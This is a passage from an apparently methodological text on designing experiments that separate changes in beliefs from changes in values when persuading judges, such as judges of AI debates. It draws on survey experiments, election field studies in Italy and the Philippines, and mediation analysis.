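The 15 points combine two things. One is the indirect effect, the part of the debate's effect that passes through the judges' beliefs about the stipulated facts. The other is an interaction: the debate may have more effect under the facts the judges would otherwise assume than under the stipulated ones. To see how much this matters, suppose the stipulated facts are a 10 percent chance that crime will fall and a 20 percent chance of regular wrongful stops. Two quite different debates would produce the same four averages:

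| Account | What the debate changes | Own view of the facts | Stipulated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | w1 rises from 50 to 100 | 40% to 60% | 45% to 50% |
| Mostly beliefs | p1 rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and something else adds 5 points | 40% to 60% | 45% to 50% |

In the values-only account, judges start at 50 + 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = 40. When the debate doubles the weight they give to less crime, support rises to 50 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 60. Under the stipulated facts, the same change in values raises support only from 50 + 0.1 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 45 to 50 + 0.1 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 50, because a judge who thinks the system will probably fail has little reason to support it, however much they care about crime. Stipulating the facts therefore removes 15 points of the debate's 20-point effect, even though the debate changed no beliefs.

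In the mostly-beliefs account, the rise in p1 adds 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, all of them an indirect effect, and they disappear when the experimenter fixes p1. The experimenter can therefore say that 15 of the 20 points depended on what the judges assumed about crime and wrongful stops, but not that the debate produced those points by changing those assumptions.

The eliminated effect is not always a share of the total, either. Acharya and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Americans were less willing to support a military strike on a country developing nuclear weapons if it was a democracy. When participants read that the country wanted the weapons for a conflict in its region, the estimated effect of democracy more than doubled. This may be because people who did not get this information imagined a worse threat, such as North Korea, and so cared less about whether the country was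 a democracy.

A second set of stipulated facts can help distinguish the two accounts. *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves* used a similar arrangement to study people who feel worse off than others. Its researchers led some participants to think upward economic mobility was high and others to think it was low, and left a third group to their own view. Suppose some facial recognition judges assume a 30 percent chance that crime will fall, instead of 10 percent, while the chance of wrongful stops stays at 20 percent. In the values-only account, the debate now raises support from 55 to 70, three times as much as before. In the mostly-beliefs account, it raises support from 55 to 60, the same 5 points as before. An effect that grows with the stipulated probability suggests that the debate made judges care more about crime.

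### When judges fill in or reject the facts

These calculations assume that judges accept the stipulated facts and do not change their minds about anything else that matters. Political scientists have studied a version of this problem under the name *information equivalence*. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they lead people to different beliefs about the feature under study but the same beliefs about background features.

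Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, tested this on 3,080 Americans using another version of the military strikes experiment. They told some participants that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They then asked about ten background features of the country as it had been ten years earlier, such as its region, religion, wealth and trade with the United States. If the description changed only beliefs about the system of government, both groups should have given the same answers to these placebo questions. With the basic description, the answers differed significantly on all ten. Participants who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and an ally of the United States, because they had filled in the missing details from what they knew of real democracies.

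Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Asking people to think in general terms.** Some participants read that the scenario was not about any specific country. This made little difference.
- **Stating more details.** Information about alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on others such as religion or region.
- **Giving a chance cause.** In this version, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived, and democracy with him, or died, and the army took over. Because luck decided the outcome, it told participants little about the country's background. This remedy reduced the differences most.

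Judges in a debate experiment can fill in facts in the same way. Suppose the experimenter stipulates the chances of less crime and of wrongful stops, but not the chance that the police will use the system to track protesters. Judges who learn during the debate that a law forbids such tracking will become more supportive of the system. All 5 surviving points could then come from a changed belief about tracking.

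To check for this, the experimenter should ask every judge who received the stipulated facts what they believe about several other facts. If those who heard the debate answer differently from those who did not, the remaining effect may be partly due to changed beliefs. The experimenter can then stipulate those facts too, but Dafoe and colleagues warn that a scenario with many fixed details can become implausible, and that fixing one detail can strengthen the treatment's effect on beliefs about another. For example, if participants learn that a country is in the Middle East, calling it a democracy may affect their beliefs about its religion even more.

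When an experimenter compares two sets of stipulated facts, it can help to attribute the difference between them to chance. If one scenario has 20 wrongful stops a year and another has 200, judges may conclude that the police are more careless in the second. The experimenter could instead explain that the city was equally likely to receive either of two batches of cameras, and that one batch happened to produce more false matches. Stating the odds is important. In a related experiment on subsidised childcare, a lottery allocated places at an employer's day-care centre, but winners and losers still formed somewhat different views of the employer. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that winners may have assumed there were more places. The camera explanation may also make judges mind a wrongful stop less, because they can blame the manufacturer.

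The other danger is that judges reject the stipulation. In the mostly-beliefs account, suppose judges move only halfway from their own probabilities to the stipulated ones. Those who heard no debate then use 0.25 for less crime and those who heard it use 0.4, while both groups use 0.4 for wrongful stops. Average support is 42.5 without the debate and 55 with it, so 12.5 points of the debate's effect survive instead of 5. The experimenter would therefore underestimate how much of the effect came from changed beliefs. Acharya and colleagues conclude more generally that the eliminated effect tends to be too small if a stipulation moves beliefs only weakly, but never in the wrong direction.

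The experimenter can detect this by asking judges, after the verdict, how likely each stipulated outcome is in the scenario. Judges who heard the debate and judges who didn't should both repeat roughly the numbers they received. Any gap between the two groups suggests that the debate still affected the beliefs the experimenter was trying to fix. Setting the scenario in an imaginary city also helps, because judges then don't have to set aside what they know about their own.

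Finally, a stipulation can affect the verdict by drawing attention to the facts it mentions. Acharya and colleagues give the example of participants who see a nominee's party, conclude that the study is about parties and give party more importance. An experimenter can test for this by asking judges for their probabilities and then telling only some of them to assume exactly the numbers they gave. If the two groups' verdicts differ, the stipulation itself has an effect.

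### Parallel and crossover designs

Estimating the indirect effect requires further assumptions or a different experimental design. A common approach is to show in one experiment that the treatment changes a belief, and in another that the belief changes the outcome. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, point out that this approach can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

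Suppose a debate is about whether facial recognition will lead to more fines for minor offences. Half the judges dislike such fines, with a weight of −20, and the debate raises the probability they assign to more fines by 0.5, which lowers their support by 10 points. The other half welcome the fines, with a weight of 60, and the debate lowers the probability they assign by 0.1, which lowers their support by 6 points. On average, the debate raises the probability by 0.2, and the average weight is +20. Multiplying these averages gives a 4-point increase in support through this belief, but the actual average change is an 8-point decrease.

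In the *parallel design*, the experimenter randomly divides the judges between two experiments. The first varies only whether they hear the debate. The second varies both the debate and the facts they assume, as with the two sets of stipulated facts above. If the debate's direct effect on each judge is the same whatever the facts, subtracting it from the total effect leaves the indirect effect. In the mostly-beliefs account this gives the correct answer, 20 − 5 = 15.

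The assumption must hold for every judge, not just on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which interactions cancel out between two types of people. The calculation gives an indirect effect of zero, although the true effect is as large as possible. A constant average effect across two sets of facts therefore supports the assumption but does not prove it. The assumption is also doubtful whenever values may have changed, because changed weights multiply the probabilities.

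Without this assumption, the parallel design gives only a range of possible values for the effect. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population. They modelled it on a real experiment in which a negative news story with a picture of a Latino immigrant increased both anxiety and opposition to immigration. In the simulation, the story raised opposition by 30 percentage points through anxiety. Varying only the story would place this effect between −18 and 83 points, so its direction would be unknown. Varying anxiety as well would narrow the range to 9 to 69 points.

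The *crossover design* avoids the assumption of no interaction by using the same judges twice. One part of it suits debates particularly well:

1. Group A hears the debate and gives a verdict.
2. Group B states its probabilities and gives a verdict without hearing the debate.
3. Group B then hears the debate and gives a second verdict, with each judge assuming the probabilities they stated at the start.
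4. The indirect effect is Group A's average verdict minus Group B's second one. Both groups have heard the debate, but only Group A is using the beliefs that the debate produced.

This separates the two accounts, which the stipulated-facts design could not do. Group A's average is 60 in both accounts. In the values-only account, Group B's second verdict is 50 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 60, so the indirect effect is zero. In the mostly-beliefs account, it is 50 + 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 + 5 = 45, so the indirect effect is 15.

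The full crossover design also takes Group A back to the condition without the debate, but judges cannot forget what they have heard. Even the shorter version requires that giving a first verdict does not affect the second, for example because judges want to seem consistent. As a partial check, Imai and colleagues suggest leaving some people free to form their own view of the mediator in the second round. In the debate experiment, these members of Group B should reach about the same average verdict as Group A. The check does not test whether judges can reason from their old probabilities after a debate has persuaded them that those probabilities were wrong.

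An experimenter who can't set judges' beliefs directly can use an *encouragement design*, in which some judges read extra evidence after the debate, such as an independent evaluation that makes a fall in crime seem more likely or less likely. The evidence must affect the verdict only through the belief, and it must not move any judge's belief in the opposite direction, as it might if the judge distrusts official reports. The method is most informative about the indirect effect among judges whose beliefs respond to the evidence. In the simulation by Imai and colleagues, it put the indirect effect for the whole population between 3 and 72 points, a slightly wider range than the parallel design gave.

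All these designs fix or influence beliefs, which is usually easier than doing the same to values, although a later section describes experiments that assign people their values through payments. The best choice depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable design | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do facts or value appeals win more support? | Four arms | Debaters keep to their assigned content |
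| Does the debate still have an effect when the facts are fixed? | One set of stipulated facts | Judges accept the stipulation, and it affects the verdict only through beliefs |
| Does that effect depend on which facts are true? | Two or more sets of stipulated facts | The same, and the scenarios do not differ in other ways |
| How much of the effect passes through beliefs, if each judge takes part only once? | Parallel | No interaction for any judge, or else the answer is only a range |
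| How much passes through beliefs, if judges can give two verdicts? | Crossover | The first verdict does not affect the second, and judges can reason from their earlier beliefs |
| How much passes through beliefs, if judges reject stipulated facts? | Encouragement | Extra evidence affects the verdict only through beliefs and moves nobody the wrong way |

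## Dividing a changed verdict between beliefs and values

Suppose an experimenter has measured the facial recognition judge's probabilities and weights separately, because they cannot be inferred from the verdict alone. During the debate, the judge's probability that the system will cut violent crime (p1) rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and the probability of regular wrongful stops (p2) fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The weight on less crime (w1) rose from 50 to 55, and the weight on wrongful stops (w2) fell from 50 to 45. Support therefore rose from −10 to 0.6 × 55 − 0.5 × 45 = 10.5. The experimenter must decide how much of this 20.5-point rise to attribute to beliefs and how much to values.

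### Scoring the verdict four ways

One method is to calculate the support of two imaginary judges, one with the new beliefs and old values, and the other with the old beliefs and new values.

| | Old values (50 and 50) | New values (55 and 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Old beliefs (0.4 and 0.6) | −10 | −5 |
| New beliefs (0.6 and 0.5) | 5 | 10.5 |

The new beliefs alone add 15 points and the new values alone add 5. The remaining 0.5 of the 20.5-point change comes from the interaction between the two. The judge became more confident that crime would fall and came to care more about it, which adds an extra 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. But the judge also came to mind wrongful stops less, so learning that they are rarer matters less, which takes away 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

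The interaction can't be attributed to beliefs or values alone, so the division depends on which the experimenter changes first. Beliefs account for 15 points and values for 5.5 if beliefs change first, while beliefs account for 15.5 and values for 5 if values change first. Averaging the two orders splits the interaction equally, giving 15.25 points for beliefs and 5.25 for values. This is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the judge makes it the correct one.

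Here the choice hardly matters because the interaction is so small. It would matter if a debate doubled both p1, from 0.4 to 0.8, and w1, from 50 to 100. The prospect of less crime would then contribute 80 points instead of 20. The new belief alone, the new value alone, and the interaction would each account for 20 points of the 60-point rise. Depending on how the interaction is assigned, beliefs could account for anything from a third to two-thirds of the rise, so the experimenter should report the interaction separately.

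Points are also better to report than percentages. Suppose the weights had moved the other way, to 45 for less crime and 55 for wrongful stops. Support would have risen by only 9.5 points, with beliefs adding 15, values subtracting 5 and the interaction subtracting 0.5. Beliefs would then account for 158 percent of the change, which is correct but hard to interpret. With many judges, the experimenter should calculate the division for each judge before averaging, to avoid the error in the earlier example about fines.

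### Whether new beliefs alone would have changed the verdict

In AI debate, a debater earns the reward by winning the verdict, however narrowly, so the most useful number in the table may be the 5 in the bottom left. With the new beliefs and the old values, the judge would still have switched to supporting facial recognition, so the debater would have won without changing the judge's values. Changing only the judge's values would have left the judge opposed.

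The points assigned to beliefs and values do not show this. Three judges could change their probabilities and weights in exactly the same way but feel differently about something the debate did not cover, such as the cost of the system.

| Effect of cost on support | Before | New beliefs only | New values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 5 | −5 | 10.5 |
| −6 | −16 | −1 | −11 | 4.5 |
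| +6 | −4 | 11 | 1 | 16.5 |

For all three judges, the new beliefs add 15 points, the new values 5 and the interaction 0.5. The first judge would have changed sides on the new beliefs alone. The second needed both changes, and the third would have changed sides on either one. The second judge is the most worrying case for someone concerned about manipulation, because the debater would have lost without the change in values, even though beliefs explain about three-quarters of that judge's movement.

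An experimenter with many judges can count how many of those who changed sides fall into each group. Judges whose imaginary scores are close to zero, like the second judge's −1, need a separate category, because a small error in any of the measurements could move them into a different group.

### Checking the computed score

These calculations assume that the judge's support follows the formula, so the experimenter should compare the computed score with the verdict the judge gave. If the judge's stated support after the debate is 25 rather than the computed 10.5, the debate raised support by 35 points, but the measured beliefs and values explain only 20.5 of them. The other 14.5 may come from a belief that the experimenter did not ask about, or from a shift in attention. Reporting that beliefs caused three-quarters of the change would be misleading, because they caused three-quarters of only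 the 20.5 points that the formula explains.

The comparison is a fair test only if the experimenter did not use the same verdict to calculate the weights. If the weights come from the judge's overall support and one trade-off question, the score will match that support perfectly, even if every answer was wrong. It is better to calculate the weights from verdicts on stipulated facts, then predict the verdict the judge gives on their own view of the facts.

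When verdicts are yes or no, a high rate of correct predictions may mean little. If 70 percent of judges support the policy, someone who guesses "support" every time will be right 70 percent of the time. The experimenter should also check the predictions separately for judges who changed sides, because most judges may keep their original view, and a formula can then predict most verdicts correctly while failing on the people whose change it is supposed to explain.

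### Estimating weights from beliefs and choices

Researchers can also work out people's weights without asking about their values. In *structural estimation*, they write a formula for how beliefs and values produce a choice, measure the beliefs, observe the choices, and calculate which weights best fit those choices.

Suppose many judges state their probabilities and their support for facial recognition without hearing a debate. Those who put the probability that crime will fall (p1) at 0.6 support facial recognition by 10 points more on average than those who put p1 at 0.4 and agree with them on everything else. The weight on less crime is therefore 10 / 0.2 = 50. If the same difference in belief goes with 11 points among judges who heard the debate, their weight is 11 / 0.2 = 55. The debate may also have made the judges more confident that crime will fall, but that does not affect the calculation,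 which depends only on how strongly support varies with belief within each group.

Votes and yes-or-no verdicts need an extra step. Researchers usually assume that a person's preference for an option is its expected utility plus a random term, which stands for everything they have not measured. In the common *logit* version, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(EU_A − EU_B))

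If the two options have equal expected utility, the person is equally likely to choose either. If A's expected utility is one unit higher, the probability of choosing A is 73 percent, and if it is two units higher, 88 percent. The researchers then find the weights that make the observed choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

The estimated weights are measured relative to the size of the random term. If a debate made judges choose more consistently, all their estimated weights would rise by the same proportion, even if they cared no more about anything. The ratio of one weight to another is therefore more informative than the size of either.

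### A mayoral campaign in Italy

*How Do Voters Respond to Information?* (Kendall, Nannicini and Trebbi, 2014) uses structural estimation to study a real election. In May 2011, the centre-left mayor of Arezzo, a city of about 100,000 people, was standing for re-election and let the researchers randomise part of his campaign. They divided the city's 95 voting precincts into four groups. One received a message about his competence, one a message about his ideology, one both messages and one neither. The messages went out by post, and in half the precincts that received them, volunteers also telephoned about a quarter of households and played them a recording of the mayor.

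The competence message mentioned 100 million euros of investment and a city development plan that had ranked first in Tuscany. The ideology message, which leaned left, described new public nursery schools, help for elderly people at home, and housing and meals for people in need.

The researchers surveyed 2,042 voters before the messages went out and interviewed 1,455 of them again the day after the election. They wanted to know how likely each voter thought it was that each of the two main candidates had a given combination of competence and ideology. With ten levels of competence and five of ideology, asking directly would have taken 100 questions. Instead, voters marked each candidate's competence out of 10, as in Italian schools, and placed each candidate on a left-right scale. They also said how sure they were and in which direction they might be wrong.

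The researchers turned these answers into probabilities. Someone who was certain that the mayor was on the centre-left got a probability of 1 for that position, and someone who had no idea got 0.2 for each of the five positions. For people in between, they estimated the probabilities along with the weights. In the best fit, the position a voter named got a probability of 0.58 if the voter was "rather uncertain" about it and 0.38 if the voter was "very uncertain".

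The messages sent only by post had no clear effect. The telephone messages had these effects:

| Message | Mayor's official vote share | Votes reported in the survey | Beliefs about the mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +4.1 points | +9.5 points | Mark out of 10 rose by 0.33 |
| Ideology | +1.3 points (not significant) | +1.8 points (not significant) | Moved 0.10 to the left on a five-point scale |

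The competence message had a larger effect in the survey partly because everyone surveyed in those precincts had received the call. Each message changed beliefs by about 5 percent of the average answer. The ideology message also led voters to place the mayor's main opponent further to the right, although it did not mention her.

Kendall and colleagues explain the difference in votes by whose beliefs each message changed and what those voters cared about. The ideology message mainly changed the beliefs of centrist voters, and the estimated weights suggest that centrists cared little about how far a candidate's position was from their own. The competence message mainly affected voters who had been unsure how competent the mayor was, and these voters put a large weight on competence.

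This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong. The official results were not precise enough to show that the competence message worked better than the ideology message, and in the survey the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimate that centrists did not mind ideological distance was also very imprecise, and it appears only when the model allows left-wing, centrist and right-wing voters to have different weights. Kendall and colleagues also published alternative estimates with the study, including a version that gives all voters the same weights. That version implies that voters in general did mind the distance, but it fits the votes clearly worse.

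The model correctly predicted 88.7 percent of the votes that people disclosed, compared with about 70 percent for guessing the mayor every time. The researchers then used it to calculate how people would have voted with different beliefs and the same weights, which corresponds to the "new beliefs, old values" cell for the facial recognition judge. For each voter who had not received the competence message, they found a similar voter who had, and applied that voter's change in beliefs. They estimated that sending everyone the competence message would have raised the mayor's vote share by 2.2 points compared with sending no messages, and that sending everyone the ideology message would have lowered it by 2.2 points. The experiment can't confirm the estimate for the ideology message, because the margin of error on that message's measured effect in the survey was almost 10 points either way.

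For a study of persuasion, the main limitation is that the model used the same weights for voters whichever message they received. If a message made people care more about competence, the effect would have been attributed to beliefs or chance. The messages may well have had this effect, since the recordings did more than state facts. The mayor ended one by asking voters to reward his competence and effort, and the other with "Make SOLIDARITY win!" The experiment therefore shows that changing beliefs does not always change votes, but it does not show that the competence message won votes only by changing beliefs.

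### Campaign promises in the Philippines

A later experiment in the Philippines, *Making policies matter* (Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, 2021), allowed the weights to change. It studied the 2016 mayoral elections in seven municipalities. Philippine mayors have wide control over local spending, but their campaigns rarely discuss policy and often involve buying votes or doing favours for supporters.

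Before the election, the researchers gave each candidate 20 tokens, each worth 5 percent of the local development budget, and asked them to divide the tokens among ten areas such as health, education and roads. A Catholic voter education group printed the results on flyers and delivered them to homes in randomly selected villages during the week before the vote. Of the 158 villages in the study, 54 received the candidates' 2016 promises, 50 received their promises from both 2013 and 2016, and 54 received nothing.

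After the election, interviewers visited 3,476 voters. The voters marked a ballot and sealed it in an envelope so the interviewer could not see their choice. They then divided tokens to show their ideal budget, and again to show the budget they expected from each candidate. The interviewers also asked how certain the voters were of these expectations, and which candidates they associated with qualities such as honesty and competence.

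The flyers changed factual beliefs. Voters who received them were more certain what the candidates would do, and their expectations were slightly closer to the actual promises. In villages where the incumbent had kept the 2013 promises, voters who saw both sets of promises were more likely to consider the incumbent honest and capable. Those flyers also raised the incumbent's support by about 13 points more in these villages than in villages where the incumbent had broken the 2013 promises.

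Voters who received flyers also relied more on policy when choosing a candidate. An increase of one standard deviation in how much closer the incumbent's expected budget was to the voter's ideal than the challenger's raised support for the incumbent by 3 to 4 percentage points more than it did among other voters. This could have happened because the flyers gave people better information about the budgets or because they made people give budgets more weight. To separate these explanations, Cruz and colleagues used a formula that in simplified form is

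Utility = α × tie + γ × qualities − ω × distance^ζ + random term

The tie is a family or personal connection to the candidate, and the distance is the gap between the voter's ideal budget and the budget they expect from that candidate. The weight on policy is ω, the weight on ties is α, and the exponent ζ controls how quickly the loss grows with distance. The researchers took the expected budgets from the voters' own answers, so a difference in ω means that voters with the same beliefs about the budgets respond to them differently.

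Cruz and colleagues describe the result as a rise in the weight on policy from 0.71 to 0.99 and a fall in the weight on ties from 0.37 to 0.28. However, the first number in each pair comes from a version of the model that gives all voters the same weights, including those who received flyers. When the researchers estimated the groups separately, the contrast was larger but the estimates were less certain:

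| Weight | All voters together | No flyers | Flyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (ω) | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Ties (α) | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The standard errors for the two groups are 0.28 and 0.26 for the weight on policy, and 0.15 and 0.11 for the weight on ties. If the estimates are independent, the policy weights differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. The ties weights differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

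Cruz and colleagues also tested whether letting the weights differ between groups improved the fit of the whole model, and reported a p-value of 0.038. They assumed that seven weights could differ, but they list estimates for eight (policy, ties and six personal qualities). With eight, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance.

A general increase in consistency would not explain the pattern, because it would have raised both weights. Without flyers, the weight on policy was about 0.2 times the weight on ties, and with flyers it was about 3.5 times, although both ratios are very uncertain.

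### What the Philippine experiment identifies

The flyers do not seem to have changed how voters wanted the money spent. In all ten areas, the average share voters considered ideal differed by less than half a percentage point between those who received flyers and those who did not. In both groups, farmers wanted agriculture's share to be 4 to 5 percentage points higher than other comparable voters did. Voters who received flyers were also no more likely to want the locally popular candidate's budget, as they would have been if they had adopted the views of the candidate they supported.

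The experiment is therefore evidence that voters gave more weight to policy as a whole, while their policy goals stayed the same. In the published version of the study, *Making policies matter*, Cruz et al. (2024) call this a rise in the *salience* of policy relative to voters' other concerns. If the flyers only brought the budget to mind, they changed what voters paid attention to, and an experimenter following the coding rules described earlier would not record that as a changed value.

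The change may also have come from a belief that nobody measured. The front of the flyer told voters that the mayor makes important decisions about how the municipality spends its money. Inside, it said that the voter education group would monitor whether the winner kept the promises. Learning either fact would give voters a good reason to pay more attention to the candidates' budgets, even if their values had not changed. The interviewers asked what each candidate would do with the money, but the formula does not include beliefs about the mayor's power or the monitoring. The same mistake would occur in a debate experiment if a debater convinced judges that their verdict would determine the city's policy, and a researcher concluded that the judges had come to care more about crime.

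Giving policy more weight does not necessarily change who wins. Cruz and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the voters without flyers had kept their beliefs but weighed policy as heavily as the other group did. The incumbent's predicted vote share changed by no more than one percentage point in any municipality. These voters expected similar budgets from the candidates, so giving the budgets more weight made little difference.

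Changing beliefs about the incumbent's character had a larger effect on the few voters it applied to. Among those who did not already consider the incumbent both honest and capable, the calculated probability of voting for the incumbent rose from 37 to 47 percent when the researchers changed those beliefs and kept the weights the same.

The model does not predict votes very well, so all these calculations should be treated with caution. It predicted an average of 69 percent of votes correctly across the seven municipalities, while guessing the incumbent every time would have averaged about 66 percent. In Burgos, the model was right 76 percent of the time, but guessing the incumbent would have been right 84 percent of the time. The formula evidently left out much of what decided these votes. If any of the missing factors were also related to voters' beliefs, the estimated weights may be wrong.

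### How a changed weight can appear by mistake

Cruz and colleagues could not survey voters before the campaign began, because the candidates had already started early activities. Random selection of villages makes the two groups similar on average, but voters who end up with the same beliefs may still differ between groups. Suppose that people without flyers who know the mayor's spending plans mostly heard about them from relatives in the mayor's circle, and vote for the mayor out of loyalty. In the group that received flyers, many voters with the same knowledge got it from the flyer. Comparing these voters would make it look as if the flyers had made loyalty matter less and policy matter more. The model includes ties to the incumbent, but only as a yes-or-no measure that doesn't capture how strong they are.

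A survey before the flyers arrived would have let the researchers compare people who started with the same beliefs and check that the two groups started with the same weights. When people are surveyed only after the election, someone who voted out of loyalty may say that their candidate would spend the money well, which makes the vote look like a decision about policy.

Assuming the wrong formula can also make values seem to change when they have not. Suppose people judging facial recognition mind each wrongful stop more when there are more of them, so that 100 stops a year lower their support by 12.5 points and 200 stops lower it by 50. Judges who have not heard the debate expect between 100 and 200 stops, and going from 100 to 200 lowers their support by 37.5 points. The debate convinces other judges that there will be fewer than 100 stops, and going from 0 to 100 lowers their support by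 only 12.5 points. A researcher who assumes that every stop is equally bad will conclude that the debate made judges care a third as much about wrongful stops, although it changed only their beliefs.

The Philippine formula is more flexible than this because the researchers estimated ζ from the data. Their estimate of 0.21 means that a budget ten times as far from the voter's ideal is only about 62 percent worse, so the first small departures from the ideal matter much more than further ones. But the formula uses the same curve for every voter, and the flyers changed how far voters expected the budgets to be from their ideal. If the real curve has a different shape, some of the change in ω could come from these changed expectations. Researchers can test for this by trying several plausible curves and checking whether ω still changes.

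Errors in measuring beliefs are perhaps the most serious concern in this study, because the flyers probably reduced them. Many voters without flyers must have had little idea what the candidates would do, but still had to put the tokens somewhere. Random guesses do not predict votes well, so the model would give these voters a low weight on policy even if they cared about it. The flyers would have replaced some guesses with real expectations, making the weight appear to rise.

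The questions about certainty should have helped with this problem, but they had little effect on the estimates. The model treated even voters who said they were very uncertain as if they were at least 97 percent sure of the budget they had described, though this figure is imprecise. However, the flyers made voters' stated expectations only slightly more accurate on average, so it is unclear whether guessing could explain such a large difference in weights.

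An experimenter studying debates can avoid much of this problem by estimating the weights from judges' verdicts under two sets of stipulated facts. If support is 30 points higher when judges assume an 80 percent chance that crime will fall than when they assume a 20 percent chance, w1 is 30 / 0.6 = 50. A larger difference among judges who have heard the debate would be evidence of a larger weight. This holds even if judges report their own beliefs badly, as long as they accept the stipulated probabilities.

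## Mediation analysis and the assumptions it needs

Most persuasion experiments have no stipulated facts and no second round of verdicts. Researchers randomly assign a message, then ask people what they believe and how far they favour a policy. They use *mediation analysis* to find out whether the message worked by changing a belief. This method estimates how much of a treatment's effect passed through a measured mediator, in this case the belief. Bullock and Green observe in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* that nearly every issue of the leading journals in social and personality psychology contains such an analysis. Adding one to a debate experiment would take only a few extra questions, but it relies on an assumption that can fail even when the experimenter assigns the debate at random.

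### Multiplying two coefficients

The usual procedure, which Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986, fits three regressions. Write T for the debate (1 for judges who heard it and 0 for those who did not), M for a belief and Y for support:

Y = a1 + b1 × T + error

M = a2 + b2 × T + error

Y = a3 + b3 × T + c × M + error

The coefficient b1 is the debate's total effect on support, and b2 is its effect on the belief. c is the difference in support that goes with a one-unit difference in belief among judges in the same group. Researchers take b2 × c as the indirect effect and b3 as the direct effect. In linear regressions, these two effects always add up to b1.

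Suppose a debate adds 15 points to judges' average support for facial recognition and 0.2 to the average probability they give that crime will fall. Among judges in the same group, those whose probability is 0.1 higher give the system 5 points more support, so c is 50. The indirect effect is 0.2 × 50 = 10 points, which leaves a direct effect of 5 points. The experimenter would report that two-thirds of the debate's effect passed through this belief.

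Multiplying the coefficients works only if the relationships are linear, which they rarely are when the outcome is a choice between a few answers. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) reanalysed Brader, Valentino and Suhay's experiment on immigration news and anxiety, mentioned earlier. The product was 0.347. Read as a probability, this would mean that anxiety made people 35 percentage points more likely to want less immigration, although the story's total effect was only 19.5 points.

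Imai and colleagues' own method allows for nonlinear relationships. It fits one model of the mediator and one of the outcome, and uses the first to predict each person's anxiety with and without the story. It then uses the second to predict the opinions of people who read the story, once at each of those two anxiety levels, and averages the difference. This gave an indirect effect of 10.5 points, or 54 percent of the total effect.

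### Belief content and belief importance in framing studies

Political scientists have used mediation analysis on a question similar to whether debaters change people's beliefs or their values. They study *issue frames*, messages that emphasise one aspect of an issue. A frame might change belief content (what people think is true or which considerations they have in mind), belief importance (how much they think a consideration matters), or both.

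Nelson and Oxley argued in 1999 that framing works by changing how much importance people give their beliefs. They accepted that a message can also change what people believe, but regarded that as ordinary persuasion. Related studies by Nelson and others found changes in importance on issues such as civil liberties, welfare and assisted suicide.

Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, tested both explanations on students at Danish folk high schools, which offer courses without degrees. In the main session, 328 students read a newspaper article. One version described a government plan to cut welfare benefits as a way to get people into jobs, and another described it as a cause of poverty. Both gave the same basic facts about the plan. A control group read about terrorism.

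The students then rated the importance of five considerations, such as giving people an incentive to work. To measure belief content, Slothuus asked why people receive welfare. Four possible explanations blamed the recipients, and five blamed circumstances such as the economy. With every answer converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

| Measure | Jobs article | Poverty article | Difference |
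|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the cut | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Importance of an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Importance of nobody living in poverty | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Importance of limiting costs | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Belief that recipients are responsible | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Belief that circumstances are responsible | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 (not significant) |

When Slothuus added the mediators to the regression, the effect of the article on support fell from 0.19 to 0.11. By the usual reasoning, about 42 percent of the effect passed through the measured beliefs and importance ratings. Both kinds of mediator contributed, but the results differed with students' political knowledge. The articles appeared to work through both beliefs and importance among students with moderate knowledge, but only through importance among those who knew most. Those who knew least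 showed no clear framing effect.

In *News framing and public opinion* (2012), which reports an experiment with 1,537 people, Lecheler and de Vreese also found that content and importance both mediated the effect, but in their data content was the more prominent. Both mediating effects were stronger among people who knew more about politics, whereas Slothuus had found no sign of content change among his most knowledgeable students.

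The disagreement is partly about what counts as framing. If researchers use the word only for changes in importance, then by definition a framing effect cannot work through content. The messages also matter, because a frame that contains a new argument gives people something new to believe. Even Slothuus's articles did this to some extent. The poverty article quoted an expert who said that most recipients wanted to work but lacked the skills employers wanted, which is a factual claim about why people receive welfare.

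The measures do not separate beliefs from values cleanly either. One of Slothuus's explanations for welfare was that recipients lack proper moral standards, which is partly a value judgement. The importance of "an incentive to work" overlaps with the opinion it is supposed to explain, because the opinion question described the cut as a way to give people a greater incentive to find a job. Slothuus also measured both mediators only after the students had read the articles, so some students may have rated work incentives as important because they had just decided to support the cut.

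Differences in measurement error can also make one mediator's effect look larger than another's. Suppose a frame raises support by 5 points through content and 5 through importance, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The researcher measures content perfectly, but half of the variation in the importance ratings within each group is random error. The coefficient for importance will be half its true size, so the researcher will estimate 5 points through content, 2.5 through importance and 2.5 as a direct effect. Slothuus measured content by combining several questions but measured importance with single questions, which usually contain more error.

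Slothuus's comparisons by political knowledge are also weak evidence, because the groups analyzed had only 49, 69 and 88 students. A mediator's effect may be equally strong in two small groups even if it is statistically significant in only one.

### What randomising the debate leaves open

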